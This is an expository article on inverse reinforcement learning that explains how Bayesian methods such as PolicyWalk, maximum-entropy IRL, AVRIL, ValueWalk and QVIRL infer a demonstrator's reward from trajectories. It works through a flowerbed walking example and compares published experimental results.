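# Inferring Demonstrators' Hidden Preferences from Their Trajectories

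## Trajectories, rewards and models of the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from a record of what they did. The one being observed is the demonstrator (many papers write "expert"), and the program that does the inferring is the learner. The learner takes the demonstrator's behaviour as input, such as a driver's path through a city or a pilot's movements of the controls. It outputs a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number representing how much the demonstrator wants it. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and finds, by trial and error, behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Most demonstrators are people, but *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the choices of language models.

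An inferred reward can train or guide another agent. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success in which a learner used recorded flights to infer an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features. Reinforcement learning then used the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) report that the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where a reward with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

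### The decision problem

Nearly all of this work describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has these parts:

- a set of states $s$ and a set of actions $a$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s, a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

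"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This limits what the model can represent. If a driver turns left out of habit, but the state includes only the driver's position, the model leaves out the habit, which may then look like a preference.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward,

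$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. One more quantity comes up constantly: $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on.

In IRL, the learner has the trajectories and every part of the MDP except $R$ (and sometimes $T$), and looks for the $R$ that best explains the trajectories.

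A small example has all of these parts. A person walking home can take a short route across a flowerbed (S) or a long route around it (L). There is one state, where the routes divide, and two actions. Each trajectory is a single choice, so its return is the reward of the chosen route. Suppose only two reward functions are possible. The "hurried" one gives 1 to S and 0 to L, and the "careful" one gives 0 to S and 1 to L. A learner watches the person walk home and tries to infer which reward function the person has.

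### Why infer a reward at all

A learner could skip the reward and copy the actions. Behavioural cloning does this by fitting a policy to the recorded state-action pairs, as one would fit any classifier, without assuming that the actions were good. This may be enough if the new agent will face the same situations as the demonstrator and the demonstrator was good at the task.

The usual argument for inferring a reward rather than a policy is that the reward carries over to new environments. Arora and Doshi point out that even a small change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies and the agent can use it to plan again. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". An agent that had learned to match the demonstrator's behaviour failed completely,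 but one trained on a reward inferred by Fu and colleagues' own method developed a new crawling gait. However, the guarantee behind that method holds only for deterministic transitions and rewards that depend on the state alone.

Economists infer preferences for a similar reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied so little that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict what owners would do under other rates. But Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on route choice, warn that a reward can reproduce the paths people take today and still wrongly predict how they would respond to a toll or a road closure.

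A second reason is that the agent may do better than the demonstrator. A careful person sometimes cuts across the flowerbed in a careless moment, and an agent that copies them faithfully will do so equally often. An agent with the careful reward can go around every time.

The third advantage is that people can inspect a reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote the first algorithms for IRL, argued that a reward is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. Someone can see how much weight a reward gives to flowers and object before any agent acts on it. This advantage is presumably smaller when the reward is a network with 360 million parameters.

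### The demonstrator model

To infer a reward from trajectories, the learner also needs a demonstrator model, an assumed rule by which a reward function produces behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists this model among the inputs of the problem, along with the known parts of the MDP. Taking S is evidence that the person is in a hurry only if we assume that people tend to take the route they value more. If the person did not know that the long route existed, taking S is no evidence of what they prefer.

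The simplest model is that the demonstrator acts optimally. Each demonstration then imposes the constraint that the chosen trajectory has at least as much reward as every alternative. This model is brittle because a single walk across the flowerbed rules out the careful reward, no matter what the person does afterwards.

The standard replacement is Boltzmann rationality, which makes better options more likely without making them certain. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. When each option is a trajectory, their formula is

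$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))},$$

where $r$ is the reward of the whole trajectory and the coefficient $\beta \geq 0$ stands for how reliably the demonstrator picks what is best. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the demonstrator becomes optimal. For the walk home with $\beta = 1$, a careful person takes L with probability

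$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{0}} = \frac{2.718}{3.718} \approx 0.731,$$

and a hurried person takes L with probability $e^0/(e^0 + e^1) \approx 0.269$.

| Reward function | Reward of S | Reward of L | Probability of S | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Careful | 0 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 |

With $\beta = 3$ the careful person would take L about 95% of the time.

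In a longer problem, the demonstrator makes many choices. Bajgar and colleagues, like most of the Bayesian literature, apply the formula to each action separately, with $Q^*(s,a)$ in place of $r(c)$. The formula also requires a specified set of options. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as an implicit choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. They note that nobody observes this set, so the learner may get it wrong and infer a worse reward.

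*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) argues for the exponential form, starting with a step that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. Suppose the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the gap $d$ in their values, through some function $\psi(d)$, regardless of what other options are available. With three options, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third. So $\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$, and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, $\psi(d) = e^{\beta d}$. The argument needs at least three options, so for S and L alone, many other increasing functions of the gap would work as well. Pitis also offers these conditions as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this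 way.

The same formula has two different interpretations. Economists following Daniel McFadden (1973) and John Rust (1987) assume that the person always takes the best option, but that part of the reward is visible only to that person. If these hidden rewards follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choices an observer sees have exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. In the first Bayesian version of IRL, by Ramachandran and Amir (2007), the randomness comes from the person's errors in choosing.

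The choice between these readings affects whether an agent can do better than the demonstrator. If errors explain the careful person's walks across the flowerbed, then an agent that always takes L earns 1 per walk, while one that copies the person earns 0.731. Pitis proves more generally that the return never falls as $\beta$ rises. If the person instead had private reasons on those evenings, such as a phone ringing at home, then the agent that always goes around is overriding good decisions, and the person's choices look the same in both cases.

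Boltzmann rationality has some known weak points even before anyone asks whether people fit it.

$\beta$ has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices can determine only the product of $\beta$ and the reward. The study of language models mentioned above therefore expresses utility in multiples of a fixed number of tokens, so that $\beta$ has the same unit in all of its games.

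Near-duplicate paths cause another problem. Suppose two almost identical tracks cross the flowerbed and the learner counts them as separate options. The careful person's predicted probability of going around drops from 0.731 to $e/(e+2) \approx 0.576$, though nothing about the person or the flowers has changed. This problem arises in real road networks, where many routes share most of their streets, and transport researchers have developed several corrections for it.

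The formula also leaves out learning. Someone who has just moved to the neighbourhood may take S for a week before discovering L. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models such demonstrators by putting their current estimate of the reward into the Boltzmann formula and assuming that this estimate approaches the true reward over time.

### What the learner does not know

Papers on this subject differ in how much they treat as unknown, and the difference is easy to miss because the methods look alike.

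In the hardest version of the problem, the learner must infer the entire reward function. For a park divided into 1,000 squares, with four directions of movement, this means inferring 4,000 numbers, one for each combination of square and direction. In practice, learners represent the reward with a neural network or assume some structure that reduces the number of values to infer.

The most common structure is a weighted sum of known features,

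$$R(s,a) = w_1 \phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k \phi_k(s,a),$$

which Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used in 2004 for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade one goal against another. If the features are objectives that everyone can name, only the preference weights $w$ remain to be found. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) takes this approach. Its method has a policy that accepts any set of weights as an input, and it looks for the weights under which that policy would most probably have produced the demonstrated actions. For the walk home, let the objectives be saving time, which S achieves, and sparing flowers, which L achieves. The hurried reward has weights (1, 0) and the careful reward (0, 1), but now there are people in between. Someone with weights (0.3, 0.7) takes L with probability 0.599 at $\beta = 1$.

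The learner may instead know the reward for every possible task but not which task a trajectory served. Someone who took the long route may have done so to post a letter, not because they like flowers. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) considers an agent that must learn many tasks in one environment and reuses old trajectories by assigning each to a task it would have suited. The best way to assign them is to use IRL to calculate the probability of each task given the trajectory. The same mathematics therefore applies to inferring tasks as to inferring rewards, but the problem is much easier when the true answer is on a short list.

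### Origins and the four positions

The idea of inferring preferences from choices is older than machine learning. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed what became the theory of revealed preference, in which a buyer who picks one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman posed essentially the IRL problem for linear systems with quadratic costs, which control theorists now call inverse optimal control. Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to find out what reward a natural system is optimising and to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert. They worked out the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal, found that it is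 large, and suggested picking the one that best separates the observed policy from other policies. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues fitted a probabilistic IRL model to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths held back for testing. This accuracy does not establish that the model captured the drivers' actual preferences.

Researchers now take four positions on how to infer what a demonstrator wanted from trajectories. In the Bayesian approach, the learner assumes a model of the demonstrator and computes a posterior, the probability of each candidate reward given the behaviour. In the supervised approach, the learner trains on many examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind it, and learns to map behaviour to reward. In the self-labelling approach, the learner labels trajectories with rewards, tasks or rankings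 itself, then trains on those labels. Sceptics argue that behaviour alone cannot settle what the demonstrator wanted, however much of it the learner sees.

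## The Bayesian position: assume a model of the demonstrator and compute a posterior

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a typical IRL problem contains too little information to determine a single reward. In their example, a demonstrator always heads for one particular state, then stays there with probability 40% or moves to a second or third state with equal probability. The demonstrator may want to be in the first state, or may go there only to reach one of the others. Earlier methods settled such cases with a rule for picking one reward. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a rule may discard the true reward because that reward lacks some property the rule favours.

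A Bayesian learner gives each candidate reward a probability. If the same action is best under all the probable rewards, the learner can take it. Otherwise, it can choose an action that isn't disastrous under any of them, or ask for another demonstration. Bajgar and colleagues connect this to Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should start out uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as evidence of them. They add that a single estimate hides two kinds of uncertainty, one because real demonstrations are limited and the other because some rewards would fit equally well even with unlimited demonstrations.

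### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior $P(r)$ is the probability of each candidate reward before the learner has seen any behaviour. The likelihood $P(D \mid r)$ is the probability of the demonstrations $D$ if $r$ is the true reward, and it comes from the demonstrator model. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

$$P(r \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(D \mid r')\,P(r')}, \qquad P(D \mid r) = \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_r(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*_r(s,a'))}.$$

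Here $Q^*_r$ is the optimal Q-function under reward $r$. Multiplying the action probabilities assumes that, given the reward, one choice carries no information about the next. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming that the demonstrator is trying to earn reward rather than explore, and follows a policy that stays the same over time. A practical benefit is that the data need not be complete trajectories. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists partial demonstrations and isolated state-action pairs among the inputs that Bayesian IRL can use.

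For the walk home, suppose the learner starts with probability 0.5 on each reward and sees the person take the long route once. With $\beta = 1$,

$$P(\text{careful} \mid L) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.731}{0.5 \times 0.731 + 0.5 \times 0.269} = 0.731.$$

Each further L multiplies the odds in favour of "careful" by $e^\beta$, and each S divides them by the same amount. After $n_L$ long walks and $n_S$ short ones, the posterior is therefore

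$$P(\text{careful} \mid D) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (n_L - n_S)}}.$$

| Observed walks | Posterior of "careful", β = 1 | Posterior of "careful", β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| L, L, L | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| L, L, S | 0.731 | 0.881 |

$\beta$ sets how much each observation counts. Doubling it has the same effect on the posterior as counting every walk twice. After three long walks, a learner with $\beta = 1$ assigns a probability of about 1 in 21 to the person being in a hurry, and a learner with $\beta = 2$ assigns about 1 in 400. Both have watched the same walks, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the assumed value of $\beta$. This is awkward because most methods in this section take $\beta$ as given. Bajgar and colleagues do too, and suggest inferring it along with the reward as future work.

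The prior also matters, at least early on. If the learner initially believed that one person in ten was careful, a single L at $\beta = 1$ would raise the probability that the demonstrator is careful to 0.232, and three would raise it to 0.691. Ramachandran and Amir suggest fitting the prior to the task. If most states probably have negligible reward, the prior can be concentrated near zero, and if a few states are goals, it can have peaks at high and low values. For adventure games they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, because whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure.

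They also proved that Ng and Russell's original algorithm, given an optimal and completely known policy, returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards near zero. The older method therefore had a prior too, which weakens the complaint that Bayesian IRL is arbitrary because somebody has to pick one. The choice of prior still matters, because when two rewards predict exactly the same behaviour, their likelihoods cancel and the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays at the prior ratio, however much behaviour is observed.

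### Sampling rewards

With two candidates, the learner can compute the denominator by adding two terms. If a park has 1,000 squares, each with an unknown reward, the space of candidates has 1,000 dimensions and the sum becomes an integral that nobody can solve exactly. Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the space of rewards that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step uses only the ratio of the posterior at two points, so the denominator cancels.

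Computing the likelihood takes the most computation. The learner needs $Q^*_r$ to calculate how probable the demonstrations are under a candidate reward $r$, so it must first solve the planning problem for that reward. It needs a new solution each time the walk moves to another reward.

Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, saves some of this work by storing the best policy for the current reward. After a small change to the reward, that policy is usually still the best, and the Q-values can be computed from the new reward with a linear formula. Otherwise, PolicyWalk updates the policy with a few rounds of planning, starting from the old one. In random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, its inferred rewards and policies were substantially closer to the truth than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, even though the simulated demonstrators were imperfect.

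This works when planning takes little compute. Chan and van der Schaar point out that in problems that need a deep neural network, one round of planning can take hours, and a sampler may need thousands of rounds. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tried to use fewer rounds, but Bajgar and colleagues judge that it can still handle only very small problems.

### Maximum entropy over whole paths

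Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the likelihood. Abbeel and Ng had earlier required the learner's behaviour to match the demonstrator's average feature counts, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Many distributions over paths satisfy this requirement. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that shows no preference among paths beyond what the matching requires. When transitions are deterministic, it has the form

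$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(w \cdot f(\tau')),$$

where $f(\tau)$ adds up the features along the path and $w$ holds the preference weights. This is the Boltzmann formula with whole trajectories as the options and $\beta$ absorbed into the weights.

The sum $Z(w)$, the partition function, runs over every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them. A backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each state, the total of $\exp(w \cdot f)$ over all paths from there to the destination, building each total from those of the neighbouring states. These totals give the probability of each action. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute the demonstrator's expected number of visits to each state under the model.

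The weights can then be fitted by gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones, so if drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. For deterministic transitions, the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global one. Each step takes one backward and one forward pass, with no random walk. However, gradient ascent returns a single set of weights, so maximum-entropy IRL as Ziebart and colleagues used it does not produce a posterior. It contributes a likelihood to the Bayesian position, which a Bayesian learner could combine with any prior.

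Ziebart and colleagues argue that their likelihood is better than the action-by-action one. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the same place, and two of them share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. On the way back, the junctions come in a different order, so the action-by-action model's probabilities change even though the routes are still equally good.

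This may not settle the matter. If the two nearly identical tracks across the flowerbed split only after the person has stepped onto it, there are two options at the first junction, and the action-by-action model still predicts that a careful person goes around with probability 0.731. The whole-path model includes all three routes and predicts 0.576. Which model does better seems to depend on whether routes that share a stretch are real alternatives or minor variations.

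The difference was small on real driving data. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers and tested each model on 7,403 trips.

| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Action-by-action Boltzmann | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The "nearly 80%" that Rawat and Rust cite for this experiment is an average overlap in distance. The model predicted almost the entire route for only about half of the trips.

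### Fitting a distribution with one Q-function

Chan and van der Schaar wanted a posterior without repeated planning. Their method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), uses variational inference: the learner chooses a family of simple distributions and adjusts the parameters until one member comes as close as possible to the true posterior. In AVRIL the family is Gaussian. A neural network, the reward encoder, takes in a state and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward there. The standard objective for fitting such a distribution $q(R)$ is to maximise

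$$\mathbb{E}_{R \sim q}\big[\log P(D \mid R)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R) \,\|\, P(R)\big).$$

The first term is high when rewards drawn from $q$ explain the demonstrations. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior.

The first term brings the planning problem back, because each reward drawn from $q$ has its own Q-function. AVRIL replaces all of them with one, represented by a second network $Q_\theta$. A Q-function implies a reward for each step, namely the value before the step minus the discounted value after it:

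$$\hat r = Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma\, Q_\theta(s',a').$$

AVRIL links the two networks with an extra term, $\lambda \log q(\hat r)$, which is high when the encoder assigns the implied reward a high probability. The learner can then train both networks at once, without planning inside the training loop or accessing the environment.

AVRIL could be applied to problems that samplers could not handle. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to hospital records of when doctors put intensive-care patients on a ventilator and gave them antibiotics. It predicted the doctors' decisions more accurately than the other methods they tried, and the inferred reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average. Because nobody knows the doctors' true reward, these results cannot show whether AVRIL's uncertainty was well calibrated. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational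 Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, later adapted AVRIL's objective to language models, treating each generated token as an action.

Chan and van der Schaar themselves call the use of one Q-function "theoretically suspect", since Q-values belong to a single reward and cannot represent a distribution of rewards. Bajgar and colleagues make this their main objection. They argue that a reward distribution tied to one Q-function leaves out uncertainty about the best policy and is therefore too narrow.

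Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and a step has an implied reward of 0. The variance that maximises AVRIL's objective is then $1 - \lambda$, whether the data contain that step once or a hundred times. The designer's choice of $\lambda$ therefore sets the width of the posterior, which should depend on the amount of evidence. At states the demonstrator never visited, the posterior stays as wide as the prior, so a map of AVRIL's uncertainty can still look sensible.

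Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL on a grid of nine squares with $\lambda$ set to 0.2. In five squares, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2, while the true posterior had standard deviations between 40 and 64. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, nearly all the uncertainty vanished, and at 0.1 the result was essentially the prior.

### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

Going from a reward to its optimal Q-function requires planning. The reverse takes a single step, because the Bellman equation gives the reward directly:

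$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this asymmetry in a sampler called ValueWalk, which moves through the space of Q-functions. At each point, it computes the likelihood from the Q-values and the reward from the equation above, then uses the reward to compute the prior. The change of variables also requires a correction to the prior, but omitting it made little difference in practice. Once a smooth function replaces the maximum, the whole calculation is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the gradient to make long moves to other probable points.

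Bajgar and colleagues measured the seconds needed per effective sample, a count that corrects for successive samples being alike:

| Method | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The better sampler accounts for part of the gain, and the switch to Q-values keeps the running time nearly constant between 36 and 144 states. ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching posteriors on the smallest grid, as they should.

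In that grid, the demonstrator always heads for an exit square. The exit may have a positive reward, or it may be mildly unpleasant and every other square worse. A single estimate would miss this ambiguity, but the posterior included both explanations. The samples with a negative exit were the ones in which the other squares were negative too.

ValueWalk also runs on problems with continuous states, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, but there it took between 2 and 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. Bajgar and colleagues see part of its value as a reference, because it samples from the true posterior and researchers can use those samples to measure how far off a faster method is.

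### Q-based Variational IRL

Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, uses a neural network to fit a Gaussian distribution, as AVRIL does, and works with Q-values and derives the reward from them, as ValueWalk does.

**The distribution over Q-values.** For each state-action pair $x = (s,a)$, the network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$, a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ and an embedding $e(x)$, a short list of numbers that places similar pairs close together. A kernel $k$ turns the distance between two embeddings into a correlation, so that

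$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(Q^*(x), Q^*(x')\big) = \sigma(x)\,\sigma(x')\,k\big(e(x), e(x')\big).$$

The correlations are essential. Adding 5 to the Q-values of both S and L changes none of the person's choices, so demonstrations can reveal the gap between the two values while leaving their level almost unknown. A learner that treated the two Q-values as independent could not be sure of the gap while unsure of the level.

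**From Q-values to rewards.** QVIRL uses the same Bellman step as ValueWalk, now applied to distributions. The difficulty is the maximum over next actions, because the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. Bajgar and colleagues use an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two jointly Gaussian variables, exact formulas give the mean and variance of the larger one. The mean is

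$$\mu_1 \Phi(\nu) + \mu_2 \Phi(-\nu) + \omega\,\phi(\nu), \qquad \omega^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{12}, \quad \nu = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\omega},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. QVIRL treats the larger one as a Gaussian with that mean and variance, compares it with the third action, and continues until it has included all the actions. The reward is then a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, and so is itself Gaussian.

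Suppose the next state has two actions whose Q-values are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Clark's formula gives the state an expected value of 0.564, because the demonstrator can take whichever action turns out better. Bajgar and colleagues also tested a shortcut that needs less computation. It uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean, which gives a value of 0 here. The shortcut therefore underestimates the next state's value and overestimates the reward of the step leading there, but only where the learner does not know which action is best. Bajgar and colleagues found that it usually works well and recommend it as a first version for anyone reimplementing the method.

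**The likelihood.** The learner also needs the probability of each demonstrated action, averaged over the uncertain Q-values. This average has no exact formula either. For two actions whose Q-values differ by $\Delta$ on average, with variance $v$ in that difference, the approximation that QVIRL uses reduces to

$$p(a \mid s) \approx \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\beta \Delta}{\sqrt{1 + 3\beta^2 v/\pi^2}}\right)}.$$

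Uncertainty about the gap moves the prediction towards one half. With $\beta = 1$ and an average gap of 1, a learner that is certain of the gap predicts the better action with probability 0.731. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2, the prediction falls to 0.662.

**The training loss.** The network's parameters $\theta$ minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log p(a \mid s; \theta) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(R) \,\|\, P(R)\big).$$

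The first term fits the demonstrations, and the second keeps the rewards implied by the Q-values close to the prior. In a small grid the learner computes the second term over every state and action. In continuous environments it uses the demonstrated steps and, preferably, steps from elsewhere, such as the apprentice's own attempts. Without these extra steps, the learner doesn't train its uncertainty estimates in states the demonstrator never visited, where they matter most.

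Two features of this loss are somewhat suspect. In continuous environments, the second term again needs a weight $\lambda$ that the user must choose, although this one balances the prior against the data, unlike AVRIL's. Also, the first term takes the logarithm of an averaged probability, whereas the standard variational objective averages the logarithms. The usual theory therefore does not guarantee that the minimum is close to the true posterior, so the case for QVIRL depends on its experimental results.

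### How well the approximation works

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with ValueWalk and AVRIL on 100 random grids of 64 squares. On each grid, the learner received five demonstrations of at most five steps. A well-calibrated posterior's 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. In the last row of the table, 0 is the return of random behaviour and 100 is the return of the optimal policy.

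| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted actions | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

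AVRIL did this badly even though Bajgar and colleagues had tuned its $\lambda$ on separate grids. QVIRL's intervals have almost exactly the right coverage, but its predicted actions are not much closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's are, so good coverage does not mean the whole posterior is right. The learners also knew the true $\beta$ and had the prior that Bajgar and colleagues used to generate the rewards. This is a fair way to test an approximation to the posterior, but it does not measure calibration when the demonstrator is a person whom the Boltzmann formula fits poorly.

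The larger tests measured how well an apprentice performed. The apprentice controls a spacecraft's engines in Lunar Lander and drives through traffic in Highway. In both, QVIRL reached the demonstrator's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs. The other methods caught up by 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and 3 in Highway. QVIRL also predicted unseen actions well after a single demonstration, while the other methods overfitted at first.

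QVIRL learned to play two Atari games with only screen pixels as observations, which no previous Bayesian IRL method had managed. From 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns one Q-function and gives no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740. Plain behavioural cloning scored 19.1 and 597, and AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658. On these games, QVIRL provided a posterior with little or no loss in performance, but it did not play better than IQ-Learn. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor.

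### Acting cautiously

An agent that only maximises its expected return can choose its policy using just the posterior mean of the reward, so the width of the posterior doesn't matter. For any fixed policy, the return is a linear function of the reward, so the average return over the posterior equals the return under the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir used this to prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean minimises the expected loss.

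Caution therefore requires a different objective. Bajgar and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the walk home. An agent in the corner of a small grid can reach its goal quickly by crossing a square of unknown reward, or go around. The single demonstration is consistent with either route being best. Under the mean of QVIRL's posterior, crossing is worth 8.0 and going around 5.2, so the agent crosses. If it plans with the mean reward minus two standard deviations, crossing is worth 2.7, and it goes around.

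A common objective of this type is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), here the average return over the worst 10% of rewards in the posterior. On the random grids, optimising it raised ValueWalk's worst-case return from 59.9 to 62.1. QVIRL's rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, while its expected return under the posterior fell from 106.4 to 89.6. Bajgar and colleagues take QVIRL's weaker result as a sign that it captures the extremes of the posterior less faithfully than the mean. This is a limitation because a cautious agent relies on those extremes.

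### Choosing the next demonstration

The other main use of the posterior is active learning, in which the learner chooses the situation for the next demonstration. This is useful because people's time is scarce and ordinary recordings seldom include dangerous situations.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) describes a person who shows a robot how to place a vase at the centre of a table, but who may want it at the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. The paper's method, ActiveVaR, samples rewards from the posterior and calculates, for each starting state, how much the robot's current policy would lose under each reward. It then takes a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th. The robot requests a demonstration from the state where this percentile is highest, and stops requesting them when it is below a chosen threshold in every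 state. This gives people a meaningful stopping point, but one that is only as trustworthy as the posterior.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows that a more obvious approach, asking wherever the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict, can fail. If the person walking home passes through a gate with two identical openings, their choice will always be random, so the learner would keep asking about the gate and learn nothing. In one of the paper's experiments, an earlier method got stuck this way on a "jail" square, where every action was equally useless.

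The remedy is to estimate how much the next demonstration would reduce uncertainty about the reward itself, on average. Bajgar and colleagues call this criterion Reward-EIG, for expected information gain. It is zero for the gate. For the junction between S and L, starting from even odds, it is 0.16 bits at $\beta = 1$ and 0.47 bits at $\beta = 2$, out of the one bit needed to remove all uncertainty.

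An apprentice may need to know only that L is better than S, not how much better. A second criterion, PAC-EIG, therefore measures information about whether the apprentice's current action in each state is correct, nearly correct or wrong. The goal is a policy that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, its regret is at most $\epsilon$. Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations this takes, whereas earlier guarantees assumed a demonstrator who never makes mistakes.

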